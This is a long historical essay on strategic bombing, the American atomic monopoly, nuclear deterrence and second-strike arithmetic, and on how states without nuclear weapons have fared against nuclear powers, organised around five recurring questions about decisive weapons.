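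British bombers ran into the same trouble as the German ones. On 18 December 1939 German fighters, warned by radar, shot down 12 of 22 Wellingtons in daylight. The RAF switched to night raids, but its crews often could not find their targets. In 1941 a civil servant, David Butt, studied photographs from the raids and found that only a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked had come within five miles of the target. Bomber Command turned to bombing whole cities, which were easier to hit. The Americans tried daylight raids again and lost 60 of the 291 bombers they sent to Schweinfurt on 14 October 1943. They could keep up raids deep into Germany only after long-range escorts wore down the German fighter force in early 1944.

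After the German surrender, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* concluded that "Allied air power was decisive in the war in western Europe". The Air & Space Forces Association's *Airpower Was Decisive* (2009) reprinted it under that headline. The survey's own figures support the more modest claim that air power helped decide the war but did not settle it alone. German arms production rose until the middle of 1944, and the German air force accepted nearly 40,000 aircraft that year, against about 15,600 in 1942. Bombing killed some 300,000 German civilians and lowered morale, but people went on working while they had the means. The attack on synthetic oil plants did far more harm to the war effort, cutting output from 316,000 tons a month in spring 1944 to 17,000 in September. By then Allied armies were closing in from both sides.

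Rising production is also a poor measure of failure, because Germany would have produced more without the bombing, as the British historian Richard Overy argues in *Why the Allies Won* (1995). Air defence and repairs occupied some two million Germans. About a third of the guns that Germany made in 1944 were anti-aircraft guns, many of which could have destroyed tanks, and fighters left the Russian front to protect German cities. In *The Bombing War* (2013), Overy concludes that the attempt to break morale failed on its own terms. Bombing drained an enemy that was also fighting huge land battles, but it came nowhere near winning the war in days. It also drained the Allies, who lost nearly 160,000 airmen by the survey's count.

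The bombing of Japan came closest to what Douhet had imagined. On the night of 9 March 1945, 279 American bombers burned about 16 square miles of Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people. Japan had few night fighters, and its cities were largely wooden. By August the raids, including the two atomic bombs, had destroyed about 40 per cent of the built-up area of 66 cities. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) concluded that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs, a Soviet attack or a planned invasion.

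The American political scientist Robert Pape disagrees about the cause. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), he compares more than thirty air campaigns and finds that punishing civilians almost never makes a government give in. An attacker can succeed through denial, which means convincing the other side that its military strategy will fail. On his account, Japan's leaders surrendered because the naval blockade and the Soviet attack had ruined their plan to inflict unacceptable losses on an invading force. The blockade, the firebombing, the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack all came within a few months, so nobody can separate their effects with much confidence. But Japan fought on until August after Tokyo burned in March, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that bombing causes quick collapse.

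### The five questions

1. **Could the target block the weapon?** By day Britain could from 1940, well enough to make the attacks too expensive. At night it mostly could not until 1941. Germany inflicted terrible losses on bombers for years, and Japan in 1945 could do very little.
2. **How long was the lead time?** No European power had bombers to itself. Attackers in general had an advantage over the defence for a few years in the 1930s, and radar ended it by day about five years after the Daventry test. Japan never had an equivalent of the American bombers that burned its cities.
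3. **Could the holder make and deliver enough?** Germany could not in 1940. Britain and the United States could by 1944, after they had built enormous fleets and beaten the German fighters.
4. **What did the holder do with the advantage?** Germany got concessions in 1938 and 1939 partly through the fear of bombing, and later bombed Britain without forcing a surrender. The Allies bombed until the war ended.
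5. **How did the target fare?** Britain kept its independence and its government. Czechoslovakia lost both, largely without a fight. Germany was occupied by armies, and Japan surrendered before an invasion, with its cities in ruins and its emperor still on the throne.

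## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The firebombing of Tokyo had required hundreds of aircraft, but on 6 August 1945 a single American B-29 destroyed most of Hiroshima with one atomic bomb. Another B-29 bombed Nagasaki three days later. The Moscow Times (2010) puts the dead at 140,000 in Hiroshima and 80,000 in Nagasaki, though other estimates are lower. Steady losses can wear out an air force that drops ordinary explosives, but one with atomic bombs may not need to make repeated raids. Only the United States had atomic bombs for the next four years, so this case should support the argument about decisive weapons if any case does.

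### Hiroshima and Japan's surrender

The Soviet Union, until then neutral in the war with Japan, declared war on 8 August and invaded Japanese-held Manchuria within hours. Japan offered to surrender on 10 August and accepted the Allies' terms on the 14th. Historians still disagree about whether the bombs or the invasion did more to cause the surrender.

Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, argues that the invasion did more than the bombs to bring about Japan's surrender, because Japan's leaders had been counting on Moscow to mediate a peace on better terms. The day after Hiroshima, the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, was still cabling his ambassador in Moscow for an answer. The Supreme War Council, the six men who ran the war, did not meet until 9 August, after Soviet troops had crossed the border. Hasegawa thinks the invasion alone might have produced a surrender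 before November, and that the bombs alone would not have.

Ward Wilson goes further in *The Winning Weapon?* and concludes that Hiroshima played virtually no role in Japan's surrender. In Carnegie Council's *Five Myths About Nuclear Weapons* (2013), he points out that American bombers attacked 68 Japanese cities that summer and that Hiroshima ranks second in deaths, behind Tokyo. Leaders who had not surrendered after the bombing of Tokyo had no obvious reason to surrender after Hiroshima.

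In *Tsuyoshi Hasegawa vs. Sadao Asada*, the historian Sadao Asada defends the older view that the atomic bomb led Japan to surrender. Senior army leaders wanted to fight on even after the Soviet invasion, and they gave in only when the emperor told them to. Asada argues that the bomb persuaded the emperor, who had scientific training and understood its power.

The timing of the council meeting is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prime minister had already requested a meeting when he learned of the Soviet attack. He made his request on the evening of 8 August. The emperor's words support both sides. His broadcast of 15 August blamed "a new and most cruel bomb", but his message to the troops two days later cited the Soviet attack and did not mention the bomb. The Japanese government also burned many of its records before the Americans arrived, so the dispute may never end. But Japan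 had already lost its navy, its imports and large parts of its cities, so even on Asada's account the bomb ended a lost war and did not decide it by itself.

### A small and clumsy arsenal

After the war many of the scientists who had built the bomb went home, and technical trouble threatened the reactors at Hanford that made its plutonium. The political scientist Paul Avey gives the size of the American stockpile in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*:

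| Year | Atomic weapons | Total explosive power, in kilotons of TNT |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 |

Military planners estimated that they would need about 400 atomic bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). When President Harry Truman learned in 1947 how few the United States had, a witness thought he "looked grim and gray". The government kept the number so secret that the officers who wrote the war plans had to guess it. In 1946, when the United States had nine bombs, one plan called for dropping 196 on 20 Soviet cities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012).

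Delivering the bombs was just as hard. Until mid-1948 only the B-29 could carry them, and only about 30 to 35 B-29s had the necessary modifications. All of them belonged to one group in Roswell, New Mexico, and they could reach Soviet targets only from bases abroad. A team of 39 people needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. In mid-1948 the teams could assemble two bombs a day, so preparing all 50 would have taken more than three weeks.

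In October 1948 General Curtis LeMay, who had directed the firebombing of Japan, took over Strategic Air Command, the American long-range bomber force. He ordered a simulated attack, and no crew hit the target. Over 303 practice runs, half the simulated bombs landed more than 10,100 feet (about 3 kilometres) from the aiming point. At that distance, a bomb like the one used on Hiroshima would probably have killed a great many people but left the target factory standing.

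Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, adds that only 44 per cent of the command's aircraft were ready for combat in 1949, that most British runways were unsuitable and that crews had outdated information about their targets. He calls the American atomic force of these years largely a paper tiger. That seems a fair description of the equipment, but Soviet leaders treated the force as a real threat.

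### The Harmon report and Offtackle

By 1949 the United States had enough bombs for a serious attack. That year's war plan, Trojan, called for dropping 133 of them on 70 Soviet cities in about thirty days. The Secretary of Defense had asked what this would achieve, and a committee of two officers each from the army, navy and air force replied in May.

Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, assumed that every bomb would reach its target. They estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently, and could kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million. They did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. They expected most Soviet citizens to see the bombing as proof that their government had been right about the West and to become more willing to fight. The Soviet army's ability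 to advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East "would not be seriously impaired", although it would later run short of fuel.

These losses would have been appalling, but the Soviet Union had recently survived far worse in the war with Germany, which killed about 27 million of its people. The committee's view of morale also fits what happened in Britain and Germany under conventional bombing. But nobody had tried to destroy seventy cities in a month, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, called the psychological findings no more than informed opinion.

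Harmon and colleagues called the atomic bomb the only way to do rapid and serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and strongly recommended using it early. They expected it to make a long war easier to win.

The next plan, Offtackle, assumed the same. By Battle's account, its first stage called for dropping 220 atomic bombs on 104 cities. Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the planners still expected to lose most of Western Europe. The Allies would hold Britain and North Africa, bomb the Soviet Union and fight their way back onto the continent, much as they had in 1944. Official evaluators then found that Strategic Air Command could support only a third of the flights Offtackle required. They expected Soviet defences to shoot down half the bombers in a daylight raid and a third at night.

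Soviet planners seem to have pictured a future war much as American planners did. Holloway concludes that in the first five years after 1945, neither side's planners thought the atomic bomb could win a world war by itself.

### Iran, the Turkish Straits and Berlin

A weapon may frighten an opponent into concessions even if it cannot win a war. The Soviet Union backed down several times between 1945 and 1949. In August 1945, for example, Stalin asked for an occupation zone in northern Japan and dropped the request after Truman refused.

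Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the agreed withdrawal date of 2 March 1946. Iran appealed to the United States and the United Nations, and the troops were gone by May. Truman later said that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Iran had promised Stalin an oil concession, which gave him another reason to leave. When Iran broke that promise the following year, he did not send the troops back.

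In August 1946 the Soviet Union demanded shared control of the Turkish Straits, which connect the Black Sea to the Mediterranean, and moved modest forces nearby. Turkey refused, with American and British support, and the Soviet Union soon stopped pressing the demand.

The crisis over Berlin was more dangerous. The city lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany, and the United States, Britain and France occupied its western half. In June 1948 the three governments agreed to set up a West German state and announced a new currency for their zones. Stalin feared a revived Germany allied with the West, and on 24 June he cut the last road, rail and water routes from the western zones to Berlin.

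Stalin blockaded Berlin although the United States still had an atomic monopoly and his own bomb was little more than a year away. If the monopoly deterred every challenge, he would have waited for his bomb. He probably felt he could not wait, because the West German state would have existed by then.

Stalin was careful once the Berlin blockade began. The Soviet Union had about 30 to 35 divisions in Eastern Europe, while the Americans had the equivalent of two in Germany. But the Soviets made no preparations for a wider war and never seriously obstructed the airlift that supplied the city. Soviet officers kept helping to manage the air routes, and West Berliners could still buy food and coal from the Soviet zone. In May 1949 Stalin lifted the blockade and accepted Western access to the city. He got little in return except a conference, and the creation of the West German state went ahead.

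In July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, Truman sent sixty B-29s to Britain as a warning to the Soviet Union. The planes were not equipped to carry atomic bombs, and Soviet intelligence probably knew it. The crisis continued much as before.

### Two readings of Stalin

Avey thinks fear of the American bomb was one reason for this restraint. Stalin said publicly that atomic bombs could frighten only people with weak nerves, but in private he called the bomb "a powerful thing". A senior diplomat recalled the General Staff worrying about what even ten or fifteen bombs could do to Soviet cities. Six days after the blockade began, the Soviet leadership approved new air defences, chiefly for Moscow. Avey admits there is little direct evidence of the bomb's role in decisions about Berlin.

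Soviet caution might have had other causes. The Soviet Union was exhausted, and American industry could out-produce it in a long war even without atomic weapons. Avey accepts that these factors mattered too, and it is hard to say how cautious the Soviet Union would have been if nobody had invented the bomb.

Holloway agrees that the monopoly made Stalin more careful about using force, but adds that it made him less willing to compromise. Stalin expected the Americans to use the bomb to pressure him and decided to show that he could not be frightened. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, the Americans hoped that their new weapon would make Soviet negotiators more flexible, but the Soviets took a harder line than before.

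Holloway's account explains more of what happened, because the Soviet Union was not at all accommodating in Eastern Europe. Communist governments took full control of Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia while the United States alone had the bomb. The monopoly did not get Soviet troops to leave the places where they were already stationed.

In April 1949 the United States signed the North Atlantic Treaty and promised to help defend Western Europe, where the Soviet army was much stronger than any force the allies could field. Holloway thinks the atomic bomb gave American leaders confidence and made them more willing to make this commitment.

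### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to give up its monopoly in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed as a negotiator, presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs, and its inspectors could go anywhere they needed to. Any country that broke the rules would face punishment, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto the punishment. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

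The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, then discuss how to enforce the ban. At the time, only the United States had any stocks.

The order of the steps was the main obstacle. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own. This is the problem in Jervis's Stag Hunt, where disarming first is disastrous if the other side cheats.

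The Soviet Union was also unwilling to give up its veto, because it and its allies could expect to lose most votes in the United Nations. Stalin didn't want foreign inspectors travelling around his country either. The two American atomic tests at Bikini Atoll that July, during the negotiations, probably made agreement harder.

A better offer might not have worked either. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946. A few days later the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

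### The case for striking first

After efforts to put atomic weapons under international control failed, some people in the West concluded that the United States should use its lead while it lasted. The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who had helped design the Nagasaki bomb, thought war with the Soviet Union was inevitable. According to a story published after his death, he responded to talk of bombing the Soviets tomorrow by asking why not today.

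In *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1948) wrote that he had urged countries in favour of atomic control to form an alliance and threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it joined and allowed inspection. He expected Soviet troops to overrun Western Europe if war came, but thought the war would still be worth fighting.

Blitz argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* that Russell meant the threat to prevent a war. He probably hoped it would, but such a threat works only if the other side believes it, and if the Soviet Union had refused, the alliance would have had to attack or back down. Russell later made less of the distinction between threatening war and advocating it. When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it" (The Spectator,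 1996).

Several American officers held similar views. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) shows how the idea of preventive war grew out of pre-war theories of bombing, such as Douhet's, in which the side that struck first had the advantage. In 1947 the board that evaluated the Bikini tests recommended redefining aggression so that the United States could strike an enemy that was preparing an atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs passed the recommendation to Truman and left the decision to him. General George Kenney, LeMay's predecessor, argued that an attack would not count as preventive war "because we are already at war".

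The most public calls for preventive war came in the summer of 1950, after the monopoly had ended. The Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Then General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the air force removed him from his post.

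Truman rejected preventive war throughout. He wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." *NSC 68* (1950), the National Security Council's policy review after the first Soviet test, gave fuller reasons. An atomic attack would not make the Soviet government surrender, and its army could still take most of Europe and Asia. Western Europe might never recover from the war that followed, so the allies would suffer from an American decision. *NSC 68* also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and would doubt that the war was just.

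The military objection was probably reason enough on its own not to attack in the 1940s. An attack that left the Soviet army in Paris would have created the danger it was supposed to remove. The moral objection mattered more as the arsenal grew and a Soviet advance to Paris became less certain.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

The case for striking first also depended on how long the lead would last, and the Americans were badly wrong about that. The first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American one. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, collects the forecasts:

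| Who | When | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| General Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in secret |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest |
| Central Intelligence Agency | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953; mid-1950 at the earliest |

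Groves knew more than any of the others, but his forecast was the least accurate. He doubted that the Soviet Union could build the necessary industry after such heavy war damage, and he knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. Gordin points out that Groves was right about what would slow the Soviet programme. Soviet physicists had begun work during the war, and finding uranium and building plants took most of their time. The programme ran twenty months behind the Soviet government's own schedule.

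Groves mistakenly assumed that the Soviet government would behave like a normal one. Stalin could put the bomb ahead of feeding and housing his people, and he could take factories from the parts of Europe his army occupied. Uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it. Soviet spies had also supplied details of the American design, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one used on Nagasaki. Groves knew about some of the spying but seems not to have allowed for it.

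The forecasters also didn't specify what they were predicting. A first test, a working stockpile and the ability to bomb New York are years apart, and "five years" could refer to any of them. Forecasters gave that same estimate in 1945, 1947 and 1949. They had reached it through different and sometimes contradictory reasoning, so their agreement was less reassuring than it sounded.

### More bombs or more time

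The United States was short of bombs partly by choice. Truman held the military budget for 1950 to less than $15 billion, although the services had asked for $29 billion. In 1949 the stockpile grew by 120 bombs. At that rate, in a little over three years the country could have built the 400 bombs that planners wanted, although it would also have needed the aircraft and bases to deliver them.

The monopoly ended just as the American arsenal was becoming large enough to matter, so a longer lead would have made a bigger difference. If the first Soviet test had come in mid-1953, as the CIA thought most likely, the United States would have had about 1,000 bombs by then, along with jet bombers and tankers to refuel them in the air. An attack on that scale might well have destroyed the Soviet Union as an industrial state.

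It is less clear whether the United States would have used the opportunity. Even without an atomic bomb, Stalin could have retaliated by sending his army into Western Europe. American leaders also did not become more eager for preventive war as their forces grew. In 1953 President Eisenhower's planners presented it to him as one option, and he replied, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

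Another government might not have shown the same restraint. The United States had allies it wanted to keep and voters who disliked the idea of a surprise attack. Nobody knows what Stalin would have done with an atomic monopoly, and this one case is weak evidence of how other governments would act.

### The five questions

1. **Could the target block the weapon?** Japan could not. American evaluators expected Soviet defences to shoot down a third to a half of the bombers, which would have weakened an attack but left many cities in ruins.
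2. **How long was the lead time?** It was four years from test to test. For much of that period the United States could not have carried out a large attack, and the Soviet Union needed several more years before it could seriously threaten American cities.
3. **Could the holder make and deliver enough?** It had enough to destroy two Japanese cities. Against the Soviet Union it did not have enough before 1949, and even then its own experts doubted that most of the planned attack was possible.
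4. **What did the holder do with the advantage?** It bombed Japan, and then offered to give up the weapon on terms that the Soviet Union refused. It never attacked the Soviet Union or openly threatened to, but the bomb made it readier to promise to defend Western Europe.
5. **How did the side without it fare?** Japan surrendered, with its defeat already certain. The Soviet Union gave way over Iran, the Turkish Straits and Berlin, kept its hold on Eastern Europe and built a bomb of its own.

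## Nuclear weapons on both sides, and states that have none

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly, but for some years neither country could be sure of destroying the other. Harmon and his fellow officers had expected an attack with 133 atomic bombs to kill far fewer Soviet citizens than the war with Germany had. The hydrogen bomb made it possible to threaten a state's existence, and it also made states that had it harder to conquer.

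### The hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light ones, and its designers can make it almost as powerful as they like. The United States first tested one in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. An American test at Bikini in March 1954 released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT, about a thousand times the Hiroshima bomb. The distance at which blast wrecks a building grows with the cube root of the energy, so this bomb could wreck buildings ten times as far away, across an area a hundred times as large. Misses as wide as those of LeMay's crews in 1948 no longer mattered against a city.

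Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American war plans, recalls in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) a 1961 official estimate that an American attack would kill 325 million people in the Soviet Union and China within six months. Soviet forces could do comparable harm to the United States by the late 1960s. Here, a country's existence meant the lives of its population, in the most literal sense.

Schelling explains in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966) that nuclear weapons were new because they let a country destroy its enemy's population without first beating its army, so winning the battle gives the victor no protection. Armies had usually shielded the people behind them. In the First World War, for example, the Germans could not get at French civilians in large numbers until they had broken the Allied lines. Killing on this scale was already possible without nuclear weapons, since by August 1945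 the United States could have exterminated the Japanese with ordinary bombs, blockade and disease, given enough time and cruelty.

Invading a nuclear-armed state is dangerous because the invader has to send its army into a country whose government has little left to lose and can still destroy the invader's cities. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and confrontations between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and a government usually cares more about its own survival than an invader cares about removing it.

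Brodie had seen much of this in 1946, when he argued that fear of retaliation could deter an atomic attack. He thought having more bombs than the other side would make relatively little difference. He wrote that the American military had existed to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". One exception that worried him was a secret monopoly, which might arise if every country agreed to ban the bomb and one cheated.

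### Being able to strike second

All this depends on a secure second strike, and Schelling uses a gunfight in a Western town to show why. Either man can kill the other, but only the slower one dies. If their guns had left a wounded man able to shoot back, both might have been more cautious.

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that most Western writers had missed this point. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and missiles and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombers would probably never take off. Even at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand anything short of a direct hit, each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million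 chance of surviving so large an attack.

By his count, a force must meet all of six requirements to be able to retaliate. It must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy targets that may be sheltered. Meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet. For example, a submarine is hard to find but also hard to contact, and a small missile is easy to hide but can carry fewer decoys.

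Spreading bombers over more bases was a poor defence, because attacking them was cheaper. A squadron cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and one missile costing $16 million might destroy it. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the attacker's cost advantage at ten to one or more. He also criticised the American plan to base Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe. They would match the Soviet rockets, but they would be so close to Soviet territory that they might not survive long enough to retaliate.

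He feared that at times in the 1960s the United States might be unable to deter an attack. This proved too pessimistic, partly because the Soviet Union built long-range missiles more slowly than Americans expected and partly because the United States did much of what he wanted. The first American submarine with nuclear missiles went on patrol in November 1960.

The Soviet Union was the more vulnerable side. In September 1961, during another crisis over Berlin, White House adviser Carl Kaysen outlined a small surprise attack on Soviet bombers and missiles. He thought it had a fair chance of success, but a few surviving weapons could have killed millions of Americans, and President Kennedy did not attempt it. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a university course page, dates mutual deterrence only from 1968.

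### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. At least one weapon survives 63 per cent of the time, and two or more survive 26 per cent of the time.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | All of 10 | All of 100 | All of 1,000 |
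|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 35% | 0.003% | practically nil |
| 99 per cent | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9 per cent | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An attacker that wants a 90 per cent chance of destroying all of an enemy's 100 weapons therefore needs about a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one. Small arsenals are much more vulnerable. If a state had only ten weapons, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one would destroy them all about nine times in ten, but it would still be accepting a one-in-ten chance of losing a city or more.

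These figures assume that each missile's survival is independent of the others', which would not be true in a real attack. A hundred missiles may depend on the same few commanders, radio stations and codes. If the attacker also has a one-in-five chance of cutting those links, so that no order to fire gets through, its chance of complete success rises from 37 to 49 per cent. At the extreme, if all 100 weapons either survive or are destroyed together, it rises to 99 per cent, although the average number of survivors is still one. Wohlstetter was already worried about communication centres for this reason.

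Failures that affect several warheads at once can also ruin the attack. *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 2026) lists several constraints on counterforce, the use of nuclear weapons against an enemy's own nuclear forces. They include bias, an error that pushes many warheads off target in the same direction, and fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys the next one to arrive. Two warheads that each have a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo have a 99 per cent chance together if their failures are independent, but a lower chance if the first can destroy the second. The country under attack might also launch its missiles before the warheads land.

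Fearon points out that cutting command links gains an attacker only time, unless it can then destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States have also prepared for losing these links. British prime ministers write sealed orders for submarine commanders to open if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to pass on launch orders if its leaders were dead. But making it easier for a force to fire without its leaders also increases the danger that it will fire without their consent.

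### Better aim and better sensors

States have protected their missiles by hardening them in silos of concrete and steel, and by hiding or moving them. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that technology is undermining both methods, making retaliatory forces easier to destroy, and that deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent".

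Because of the cube-root rule, halving the distance by which a warhead misses a silo has the same effect as making the warhead eight times as powerful, so accurate missiles make hardening much less useful. Satellites, radar and other sensors make hiding harder. Even submarines may be easier to find, according to *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, because computers can now compare the noise expected from waves and marine life with what microphones pick up. In Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, Press adds that the same changes especially threaten command systems, which would make the independent case above too reassuring.

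In the 1970s, many Americans had a similar fear of a "window of vulnerability" in which Soviet missiles could destroy American missiles in their silos. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, notes that American bombers and submarines could still have destroyed more than 70 per cent of the Soviet Union's economic value. Critics replied that a president who had lost the missiles able to hit Soviet silos would not dare to attack Soviet cities, because the Soviets could then destroy American ones. They may have been right, but a Soviet leader who relied on this would have risked the country's destruction. Soviet records later showed that Soviet missiles had also been less accurate than American intelligence believed.

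In response to the newer worry, Fearon argues that a disarming strike requires thousands of steps to go right and that nobody can rehearse it. An attacker might calculate a 99 per cent chance of destroying each weapon but have no way to find out whether the true figure was 95. Against 100 weapons, that difference would cut the chance of destroying them all from 37 per cent to less than 1. The defender can also add decoys, move its launchers at random and build more submarines. Fearon expects these countermeasures to work even against advanced AI.

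Lieber and Press are more convincing about small arsenals than large ones. North Korea has a few dozen weapons and no quiet submarines on regular patrol, so better sensors could greatly help an attacker find its weapons. Russia and the United States each have well over a thousand deployed warheads on several kinds of launcher, which would be harder to destroy. But even a state whose arsenal could survive an attack may not be sure of it, and Fearon thinks the greater risk is that in a crisis each government will fear the other is about to fire.

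### 1962 and 1983

A government with a secure second-strike capability has time to check whether an attack is real. On at least two occasions, subordinates had to make that judgement themselves.

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) reports that the captain thought war had begun and ordered the crew to fire the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who happened to be aboard, thought the explosions were signals and refused to agree. The story rests largely on recollections from decades later, and witnesses disagree about how close the crew came to firing.

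On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. His superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the attack even if he had reported it as real. But relations between the two countries were very bad, and the United States was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet targets in about ten minutes, so they would have had little time to wait.

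Deterrence works on governments that are deciding whether to attack, and neither of these dangers began with such a decision. The long peace also does not show that the risk was small. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since 1945, the world would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for eighty years.

### Fighting a nuclear power without the bomb

Several states have gone to war with a nuclear power without getting nuclear weapons, striking first or submitting. According to the argument, a state that lacks a weapon that no one can defend against must do one of these three things.

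China sent its army into Korea in October 1950, when the United States had roughly 300 atomic bombs and China had none. The Chinese army drove the American-led forces out of North Korea and fought on until 1953. Nearly 200,000 Chinese soldiers died by China's own count, but the communist government survived and kept a friendly state on its border. In 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, although Preble and Ruiz write that both presidents suspected Israel had nuclear weapons. Egypt and Syria lost the war, but their governments survived. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in April 1982, and Britain retook them by mid-June. Argentina's military rulers soon fell from power, but the country was never in danger.

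Paul Avey, the political scientist who studied Stalin's caution during the American monopoly, offers an explanation in *Tempting Fate* (2019). He argues that leaders without nuclear weapons take an opponent's arsenal seriously, and choose wars in which the opponent would gain little by using it. A nuclear strike could alienate allies, break a norm against nuclear use and encourage other states to build bombs. A nuclear power will accept those consequences only if it faces something worse, such as the destruction of its army or an invasion of its homeland. A weaker opponent can avoid posing such a threat by keeping its aims small and finding outside support. Avey therefore concludes that states with weak conventional forces are freer to fight a nuclear power than states with strong ones.

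The three wars fit this fairly well. Schelling describes the fighting in Korea as all-out within strict limits: no nuclear weapons, no attacks on Chinese or Japanese territory, and no bombing of airfields on the American side. China was also allied with the Soviet Union, and American leaders wanted to save their nuclear bombs for a war in Europe. In 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked land that Israel had occupied in 1967. The Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, reportedly told an Israeli minister later that his army had stopped short of the Sinai passes because Israel had nuclear weapons. The remark is weak evidence, because Egyptian tanks advanced towards the passes on 14 October and the Israelis beat them back. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, 13,000 kilometres from London.

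However, these states had chosen their wars, and presumably avoided those they expected to be disastrous. Saddam Hussein did not choose the 2003 war, and the American army overthrew his government without needing nuclear weapons.

### North Korea, Libya and Ukraine

Many governments have concluded that a state without nuclear weapons is not safe. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's. Fearon argues that before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. North Korea's nuclear force now makes it quite secure against invasion.

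Libya agreed to give up its nuclear programme in December 2003. Eight years later, rebels with NATO air support overthrew its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, and killed him. North Korean officials have often cited this as a reason to keep their own nuclear weapons. Ukraine had about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads on its territory in 1991. It sent them to Russia by 1996, in return for assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

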